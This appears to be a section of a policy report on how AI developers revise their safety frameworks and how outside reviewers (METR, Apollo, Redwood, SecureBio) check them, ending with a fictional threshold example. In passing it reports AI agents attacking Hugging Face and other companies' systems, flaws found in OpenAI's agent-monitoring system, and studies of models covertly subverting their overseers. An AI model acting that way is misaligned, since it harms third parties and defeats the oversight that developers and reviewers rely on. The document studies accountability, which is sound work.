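FDA-style plans would suit narrow changes to a general-purpose model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ordinarily exempts a compressed copy of a model from extra safety measures if the original did not reach the High threshold. Under such a plan, the company would list compression as an expected change and name the biology and cybersecurity tests it would run on each copy. It would also state how far a score could rise before the copy needed a full assessment. The tests could be short, and OpenAI would no longer need a reason to suspect a problem before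 running them.

Larger changes are much harder to plan for. The alarm software has one approved use, so the FDA can judge an update by how well it detects emergencies. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and controls other programs. Further training can improve abilities that its developer was not working on, so a list of expected changes would miss some of the most dangerous ones. Unlike patients with heart monitors, some people also constantly search for ways to defeat a model's safeguards, so a safeguard that passed its test in March may fail against a new jailbreak in June even if the developer has changed nothing.

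The plans also depend on a regulator that can keep a product off the market. Developers do not need approval from California's Attorney General or the European Commission before releasing a general-purpose model. Without such a regulator, a developer could amend its change plan whenever a model failed, just as it can amend its framework now.

A device plan also allows changes only to the product. The FDA still requires the device to be safe and effective, and the manufacturer needs the agency's agreement to alter the tests in its plan. A developer that revises its safety framework, by contrast, changes the standard by which others judge its products. The FDA procedure is therefore a model for updating AI systems under a stable framework, but it offers little guidance on when the framework itself should change.

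Even with a regulator in place, a plan could cover only the changes its author could foresee. OpenAI might have written one for GPT-5.6 Sol that covered cheaper copies and improved refusals. It could not have used that plan to release Astra, which reached a level of cyber capability that Sol had not. Under the FDA's approach, the company would have had to submit a new application.

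## Outside review of developers' frameworks and safety claims

AI developers have no outside examiner with the FDA's power to refuse a change. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside organisations access to confidential evidence about their models, and both have promised more. These reviewers have no legal powers. The company invites them, agrees with them on what they may see, and makes the final decision, so the terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's skill.

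A reviewer can judge whether a developer followed its procedure, whether its safety claim is sound, or whether it was right to change its standard. Suppose a developer tests a new model on time, obtains the right signatures and reports that the model is below the threshold for biological weapons. It has followed its procedure, but the claim may still be wrong because the tests were too easy. Even if the claim is right, the model may be below the threshold only because the developer raised it a month earlier, and a reviewer who checks just the paperwork and the tests will miss that change.

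### Anthropic's rules for reviewing Risk Reports

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises a full outside review of a Risk Report if two conditions hold. The first is that the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The second is that the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully decide whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide whether the second condition is met. The Trust can also request a review of any report, or part of one, whatever the models can do, but that review may be private.

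Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and with the ways those tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

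These are good rules, though "entirely" is open to interpretation. METR, Anthropic's main reviewer so far, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it accepts free use of developers' models, and it cannot study unreleased ones without the developers' cooperation. It has less to lose from a harsh finding than a paid contractor would, but it could still lose that access.

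In a full review, reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the evidence and reasoning, explain where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish criticism, including of how Anthropic handled the review.

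Outside reviewers receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of its going to the board and the Trust. A reviewer who thinks a model is too dangerous will therefore usually be objecting to a decision that the company's leaders have already made. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the reviews by the board and the Trust, and may require this later. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to answer the reviewers, revise the report or delay a model if they disagree. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision.

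### The reviews published so far

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the automated-research threshold, so it was not required to get an outside review unless the Trust asked for one. It still arranged several reviews. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had published a pilot review of the previous report, and by October it was examining the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

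METR reviewed two other sections on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's rules for a full review include no veto, so the company can have more control over a review it arranges voluntarily than over a required one.

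METR had far more access when reviewing the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a substantial disagreement, because Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had invited METR to examine its claim that its models had not yet reached that threshold.

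METR spent about eleven weeks on the question, studying benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, examining data on training, and interviewing staff. The capability index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI explained about 80% of the acceleration.

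Outsiders can't check that last figure properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was at least able to reveal this and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, but it is much better that they know where they are doing so.

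Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the danger METR was worried about. This is a fair argument for hiding techniques, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive too.

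In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a company report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy, and new steps on safety and security. Anthropic's policy required neither the public reply to METR's finding nor the promise.

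Earlier in the year, METR had also reviewed several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and then decided which confidential information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each product release, which suits dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally.

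### When review becomes compulsory

The disagreement about the threshold is also about when Anthropic owes the public a full review. Anthropic wrote in early November, in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that she thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

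The published numbers can support either view. Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate is just short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but the confidence interval extends well above two. The ratio also depends on the baseline. If AI caused 80% of the extra growth, progress without it would have been 1.18 times the earlier rate, and the actual rate is only about 1.6 times that. But AI tools were already helping researchers before October 2025, so a baseline with no AI help would be lower and the ratio higher.

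Anthropic decides which reading is right, and it can also reword the threshold, as it did in July when it made the test harder to meet. Such a change can postpone a full outside review even if the section on outside review stays the same. Suppose a model would have crossed the old threshold in September but does not cross the new one until December. A heavily redacted Risk Report published in October would have needed a full review under the old wording but not under the new wording.

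No public evidence shows that the July revision had this effect or that Anthropic intended it to. The company has also sought reviews it was not required to seek, which suggests it was not trying to avoid scrutiny. Still, Williams and Freund objected to version 3.0 because it guaranteed independent review only under narrow conditions and left Anthropic to judge its own progress. The Trust's power to request a review, added in April, partly addresses that objection because the Trust can act before Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. But if the Trust makes no request, independent review is still guaranteed only under those narrow conditions.

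### The yearly check on procedure

Anthropic must also commission a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to procedure, so the reviewer could report that Anthropic published a Risk Report a month late, but not that the report's assessment of biological weapons was careless.

Anthropic sets fewer terms for the procedural reviewer than for reviewers of its Risk Reports. The conflict-of-interest rules and the need for the Trust's approval are in the section on reviewing Risk Reports, and the sentence on the procedural review does not mention them. Anthropic also doesn't promise to publish the result of the procedural review. When an employee reports a possible breach, Anthropic must investigate, correct the breach if the report proves right, and promptly tell the board if it involves a material safety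 risk. The policy has no matching rule for a breach that the procedural reviewer finds.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where two readings of one sentence led to opposite conclusions about compliance, the reviewer would have to decide whether to accept the company's reading. It is unclear whether Anthropic has completed one of these reviews since it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

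### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

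Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can still demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with alignment colleagues. The company likens the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is reasonable for METR's access, but METR has less authority because it can only publish, while a bank regulator can order changes.

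METR is the only evaluator with these terms. CNA describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing a critical review of the chapter on biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

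McCandlish said the work behind METR's November reports began well before this programme and was separate from it. METR now has a standing presence at Anthropic and broader rights to publish, so its later reports should be harder for the company to shape.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has used outside testers for years. According to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside organisations tested GPT-5 in areas including cyberattacks, deception and the planning of laboratory work. These tests supplemented the company's own evaluations under the Preparedness Framework.

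A pilot in July and August 2026 went further. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could study OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not disclose whether OpenAI had redacted that summary.

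Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, describes each organisation's tasks and terms in detail.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
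| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Freedom to set priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |

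These are serious subjects, and Apollo's includes whether training rewarded a model for subverting its overseers, a question that developers have an obvious reason to avoid. But the assessors have far less access than an employee would. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Apollo may freely interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

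OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI can also restrict specific information for security, technical or commercial reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian-language report on Apollo's announcement.

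The publication rules protect Apollo's findings fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the engineer's account. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but without access to Slack, assessors have fewer ways to find out whether a rumour is true.

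OpenAI chose all four organisations, and their independence varies. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain independent, but he thinks its new role looks much like contract work. He welcomes all four projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because they are brief pilots in which assessors have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain people. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broader study that included internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

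Three former OpenAI safety researchers also criticised the terms. One, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and could not see why they had to after Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. He argues that the dismissals, justified or not, may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

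It is too early to judge the programme by its results. The earliest Transluce could finish its six weeks was late December, and Apollo's project had no announced start date. Transluce and OpenAI plan another assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

### The White House accord's auditor

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that does not appoint an auditor faces no legal penalty under it.

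In an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments in its November programme support its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Four research projects with agreed scopes may well support that commitment, but none is an audit of the company's controls. An auditor would need to start from a list of the controls OpenAI claims to have and test whether each one works. It is not clear whether any of the six companies has yet appointed someone to do that.

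Reviewers' findings have no legal consequence under the accord, but regulators can act on their own evidence. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Who reviews a change to the standard

The Midas Project's Watchtower tracks changes to the policies that AI companies publish online. Monitoring of this kind can detect when a developer replaces a file without changing the version number, as Meta did in March 2025, and can preserve the old wording. It doesn't require a company's permission, so it can cover every company with a public policy, including those that invite no reviewers.

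However, it cannot show why a company changed a sentence or whether the change affected a decision about a model. It also misses changes in meaning when the wording stays the same. For example, OpenAI explained in a system card that it had meant its misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, but the framework's text did not change.

| Arrangement | Procedure followed | Safety claim sound | Change to the standard justified |
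|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Only in passing | Yes | Not a required subject |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Main commitments | No | At most, whether Anthropic followed its amendment procedure |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Can examine the company's practices | Yes | Possible, but not an announced task |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | On selected questions | No |
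| White House accord's auditor | Unclear | Safety controls | Unclear |
| Watchtower | Only if public documents reveal a breach | No | Can detect a change, but has no internal evidence about it |

No one in this table has the job of judging whether a developer should have changed its framework. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of who reviews a Risk Report, but only has to consult the Trust before the board approves a new version of the policy. The Trust therefore cannot reject a change to the threshold that determines whether such a review is compulsory.

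METR's embedded staff could do this if they chose to, because their right to publish extends to Anthropic's practices. For the July revision, they could assess the same models against the thresholds in versions 3.1 and 3.4 and report whether the new wording changed the result. The models that METR assessed in the autumn would suit this, because Anthropic already had them on 15 July, a week after the new threshold took effect.

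## When revision weakens accountability and what would preserve it

Any developer can change its safety framework without outside permission. This freedom is not a fault in itself, because many revisions since 2023 corrected mistakes. The table compares seven changes by developers with one that several institutions had to agree on, the European Union's postponement of its high-risk rules.

| Change | Who could make it | How close the rule was to binding | Disclosure | Outside review of the change | Consequence |
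|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta narrows its framework's scope, March 2025 | The company | Unknown | None | None known | None known |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | Its board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Eight days before the first release under the standard | Redline and reasons | None known | Criticism |
| Google DeepMind removes "2x" from a threshold, September 2025 | The company | Unknown | "Sharpened" definitions | None known | None known |
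| OpenAI reads an autonomy condition into a safeguard rule, February 2026 | Its leadership | At the release itself | Explanation in the system card | None known | Alleged breach of California law, no known finding |
| Anthropic drops its duty to pause, February 2026 | Its board, after consulting the Trust | Before any model reached the levels concerned, by its own account | Reasons, but no redline | Commentary afterwards | Criticism and lost trust |
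| xAI drops its honesty limit, June 2026 | The company | After one release over the limit and another just inside it | None | None known | None known |
| Anthropic narrows its AI research threshold, July 2026 | Its board, after consulting the Trust | A week before the date for which METR assessed its models | Redline and reasons | METR assessed the models, not the change | None known |
| EU postpones its high-risk duties, July 2026 | Parliament and Council, on the Commission's proposal | Six days | Exact text of every amendment | Opinions from advisory bodies | First duties start 16 months later |

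The EU and Anthropic both changed a rule days before it applied, but the EU's executive could not make the change alone. When developers disclosed their revisions, the only consequence, at most, was criticism. Anthropic, which explained its revisions at length, seems to have drawn far more criticism for them than xAI, which explained none of its own. Other companies could conclude that it is safer to say nothing about their revisions.

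### Five ways a revision can weaken accountability

**The auditor inherits the new baseline.** This happens when an auditor works from the current text and the developer doesn't mention the old one in its account of the revision. Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework is an example. Such gaps are common. Developers' accounts omitted or only partly identified 64% of the material changes that Zhu traced. Published ratings of frameworks have the same weakness, because a score may be based on a promise the developer has since withdrawn. Zhu therefore asks researchers to name the version they scored and to score the framework again after each revision. This problem is the easiest of the five to fix, because anyone who kept a copy of the old text can avoid it.

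**A company changes a rule just as the rule is about to constrain it.** Anthropic's exclusion of insiders is the clearest case. Such a change looks like an attempt to avoid the rule only if the company knew how burdensome compliance would be and the old wording required something it was not going to do. Companies usually know the burden by then, but the second condition needs evidence, because the timing fits a genuine correction just as well.

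Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some people at the time believed the security standard required stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others had always understood it to require less. He thinks the stricter goal would have been unrealistic in the time available. His account therefore suggests that Anthropic could not have met the stricter reading, but leaves open whether that reading was correct.

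A revision can weaken accountability by replacing a checkable number with a judgement, as xAI did when it replaced its honesty limit with a general test of acceptable risk. The loss matters only if outsiders could have checked the number and it measured something worth limiting. xAI's limit met the first condition better than the second. Still, Gallagher reports that the company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just below the limit. That may be a coincidence, or the limit may have influenced the company.

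**A requirement moves to a less visible document.** Anthropic moved its security audit requirement from the Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance framework. Such a move weakens accountability if readers rely on the first document and the second requires less or is harder to track over time. In this case the new passage is vaguer, Anthropic did not mention the move in its account of the revision, and it has withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework. However, California can enforce the framework and probably cannot enforce the voluntary policy, so the vaguer requirement may still protect the public better.

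**The duty becomes dependent on competitors.** Such a commitment is hard to check if outsiders cannot see what competitors are building and the developer makes the comparison itself. Anthropic reached this position gradually. Williams and Freund point out that even the 2023 policy allowed an exception, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, and version 3.0 made competitors' conduct a condition of the duty to delay. An auditor checking the current commitments has to know about the safeguards of several companies, most of which have not given the auditor access.

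### A promise that its maker can rewrite

Economists who study credible commitment start from the problem that the best plan to announce may not be the best plan to carry out. For instance, a government promises drug companies a temporary monopoly, through patents, so that they will pay for research. Once a useful drug exists, patients would be better off if anyone could make it, so the government is tempted to cancel the patent. The companies can foresee this, so they will invest only if something restrains the government, such as a court or its own need for future drugs.

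A promise to pause AI development works the same way. The promise immediately helps the developer recruit cautious researchers and reassure governments. The developer has to pause only if a dangerous model is ready before the safeguards are, perhaps years later. By then it already has the benefits, and its leaders may sincerely believe that pausing would be a mistake.

Both Karnofsky and his critics compare a binding policy to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This worked because the sailors had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied, whereas a company that can amend its own policy has not ordered anyone to refuse its changes.

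A developer that no longer wants to keep a commitment can break it or revise it, and will keep it only if that costs less than either alternative. Suppose a required delay would cost $100 million, an open breach would cost $300 million in fines and lost customers, and a revision would cost $10 million in staff time and bad publicity. The developer will revise, and would still do so if legislators doubled the cost of a breach. California's penalties raise the cost of breaking a framework, but the state requires little of a company that changes the framework first.

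Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended the original policy for stating clearly when the company would pause. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had claimed only that the conditions for pausing were clear, and that Anthropic could still change them. A critic replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

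The critic is right that such a promise is not strictly binding, but it can still have some force because revising it may embarrass the company. Karnofsky says he designed these policies to rely on that embarrassment, on the theory that companies try hard not to miss standards they have publicly associated with safety. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak without the policy. Stronger protection required work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared obligation.

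The force of a revisable promise depends partly on how its maker describes it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of it.

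Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that a company should face a penalty for withdrawing a promise even if withdrawing it is right. If a good explanation always removed the penalty, the next promise would have no force, because a company can nearly always find an explanation. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. A fair penalty would therefore be smaller for an early and open revision than for a late or silent one.

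### The case for revision

Outdated rules can direct effort to the wrong place. Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights. One of the main measures limited how fast data could leave its network, so that stealing a very large file would take longer. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

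A strict rule against loosening commitments could also lead companies to promise less from the start. Karnofsky, who always regarded the first policy as a draft, writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had thought of later changes the way his critics do.

A company that keeps an unrealistic promise may break it or find a way around it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception for reckless competitors, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the third. Relying on the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

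Finally, a pause by one company may not make the world safer. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. When he wrote, Anthropic had been in this zone for more than nine months, since activating its ASL-3 safeguards. He fears that a company that paused alone in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. He does not rule out pausing alone to warn others, but thinks a company should wait to decide until it knows the evidence and the political situation.

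The security example is persuasive, but it supports a narrow kind of revision. If limits on data transfer were the wrong priority, Anthropic should have been free to choose better defences against the same thieves, but that does not justify protecting against fewer of them.

Karnofsky's point that companies would promise less is the strongest of the four, but it is also a reason for companies to say when a policy is a draft. People can plan around a provisional policy if they know it is provisional. Anthropic's critics mainly object that its employees presented the policy as much firmer than a draft.

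The argument about a lone pause depends on a prediction of how governments and competitors would react. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred action. Nobody has tested either prediction, because no leading developer has stopped work on its next model for long.

### The 2024 prediction

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher recounts their argument, investors and suppliers of computing power fund training runs that cost billions of dollars, and will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to make AI safe must therefore act much like a profit-maximising one, or lose the resources it needs to compete.

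Anthropic's removal of its duty to pause is the best evidence for the prediction. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability at the time of reaching the most demanding thresholds within two years. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The prediction's word "easily" fits less well, since Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the change and the company lost some people's trust. But no regulator or investor is known to have penalised Anthropic for it.

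Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly about learning from design flaws. Commercial pressure and honest learning could both have produced this revision, so it alone is not enough to tell which mattered more. The wider pattern of revisions is more informative. Companies that revise because of what they have learned should find some rules too lax and others too strict, and should report both kinds of change equally well.

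Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and that developers fully identified these changes less often than changes that strengthened commitments. This supports Hermle and Leicht, though not conclusively. The early frameworks may have contained more rules that were too strict than rules that were too lax, and Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening. The difference in disclosure also nearly disappears if only changes that developers left out entirely are counted as undisclosed.

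Other cases fit the prediction poorly. Google DeepMind mostly strengthened its framework in April 2026, and Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had already built. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work, though neither was clearly required to, and OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions would be hard to explain if investors never tolerated costly caution.

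Hermle and Leicht could reply that caution is in a company's commercial interest after its agents have broken into other companies' systems, and that a voluntary pause leaves the company free to act differently next time. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it pauses for an extended period and makes a significant sacrifice by doing so. Halting some activities for a few weeks does not meet that condition.

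This evidence supports the prediction well for commitments that would stop a company from building its next model, but much less for safeguards a company can adopt while continuing to compete. Those safeguards can still prevent serious harm. Some early supporters of the policies did not expect more from voluntary action. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post by an advocate helping to refine the idea, argued that such policies made a pause more likely but could not replace regulation. Hubinger now says people should expect less of the policies because he thinks the regulation they were supposed to bring about has become extremely unlikely.

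### Remedies and their costs

Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. A good remedy should do the same, making it hard to weaken a standard without justification while keeping real corrections easy.

Redlines come close to preserving accountability because they show every edit and software can produce them in minutes. They work best for small revisions. In a complete rewrite like Anthropic's version 3.0, a redline would mark almost every line, and readers would still have to match each old commitment with its replacement.

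Under an enumeration duty, developers would do that matching for readers. Zhu proposes that they list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. By Zhu's count, the list for version 3.0 would have had 86 entries. Compiling it might take a team several days, far less work than writing the policy. If the duty applied to every developer, candid companies would also no longer draw criticism that silent ones avoid.

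A developer that classifies its own changes might call a weakening a clarification. Regulators could check a sample of the classifications, and the EU's AI Office already receives the texts it would need. When a change strengthens a standard in some ways and weakens it in others, the developer should describe each effect separately, as Anthropic could have done with the weapons threshold it rewrote in version 3.3.

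Permanent archives cost even less. A regulator could keep a dated copy of every version and publish its hash, which would prevent a company from withdrawing old texts, as Anthropic did with its compliance framework, or replacing a file under the same version number, as Meta did. If a passage turned out to reveal a security weakness, the regulator could black it out and record the date. Nobody can check a list of changes without the old text, though an archive alone would not show which changes mattered.

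Notice periods address last-minute changes. If a weakening took effect only 30 days after publication, outsiders could object before the company relied on it. But the delay could be dangerous if a company needed to act quickly. OpenAI needed stricter controls immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a waiting period would have made things worse. The delay should therefore apply only to changes that weaken a standard, including those that also strengthen it in other ways. A company might occasionally need to suspend a harmful rule at once, and could do so if an independent body agreed.

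Outside approval is a stronger safeguard than notice because the outsider can reject the change. Anthropic now only has to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it could require the Trust's approval for any weakening. However, an approving body needs time and expertise, and may become too accommodating if it depends on the company. Companies may also promise less if they need permission to withdraw a promise. It would make sense to require approval only for the few commitments that matter most, such as capability thresholds and duties to halt.

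Gallagher suggests that developers should no longer write the standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government decide what regulation should achieve, then license and oversee competing private bodies that develop the technical methods. Developers could no longer loosen their own standards, but specialists could still update the methods. These bodies do not exist yet, however, and they would need protection from a new conflict of interest, because developers might prefer whichever body required the least of them.

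A rule against regression, which would forbid a company from lowering its overall level of protection, is attractive in principle but hard to apply. For example, OpenAI's switch to Safeguards Reports brought a more thorough method but gave up a fixed limit, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether protection fell. The rule would also be hardest on the companies that had promised the most, since a company with a vague framework would have little to preserve. A minimum standard for every developer would be fairer, and companies could then experiment with measures beyond it.

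The last remedy is to judge each decision by the version in force when the company made it. This takes almost no extra work once past versions are archived. It prevents auditors from excusing a breach under a later, looser version, and protects companies from being judged by stricter rules adopted later. But it only works if everyone agrees on when each decision was made.

### One release, three versions

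Tamarack is a fictional developer. Version 4 of its framework, in force since 1 January 2027, covers any model that completes at least 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks. Tamarack will not release such a model until outside testers have spent 30 days trying to defeat its safeguards.

On 1 March, a new model completes 46% of the tasks. On 15 March, Tamarack publishes version 5, which raises the threshold to 50% and takes effect the same day. It releases the model on 22 March without outside testing. On 1 July, after criticism, it adopts version 6 with a threshold of 45%. On 1 September, an auditor examines the March release.

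| Rule for choosing the version | Version and threshold | Verdict on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Current text on the day of the audit | Version 6, 45% | Breach |
| Text in force on the day of release | Version 5, 50% | No breach |
| Text in force on the day of the test result | Version 4, 40% | Breach |
| Text in force on the day of release, if weakenings take effect after 30 days | Version 4, 40% | Breach |

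The verdict under the first rule rests on a bad reason, because Tamarack could not have followed a version it wrote three months later. The rule can also hide a breach. If the model had completed 42% of the tasks, an auditor using version 6 would have found no breach, and that version would not have shown that the company had once set the limit at 40%.

The second rule seems the most natural, but it lets Tamarack move the threshold after seeing the result. The third prevents this by fixing the threshold before the company knows the score, as the FDA does with an approved change plan. Tamarack might object that version 4 was wrong, perhaps because solutions to many of the tasks had appeared online and 46% no longer indicated a dangerous model. That would be a good reason to revise the threshold, but the company could still have arranged the outside tests for this release.

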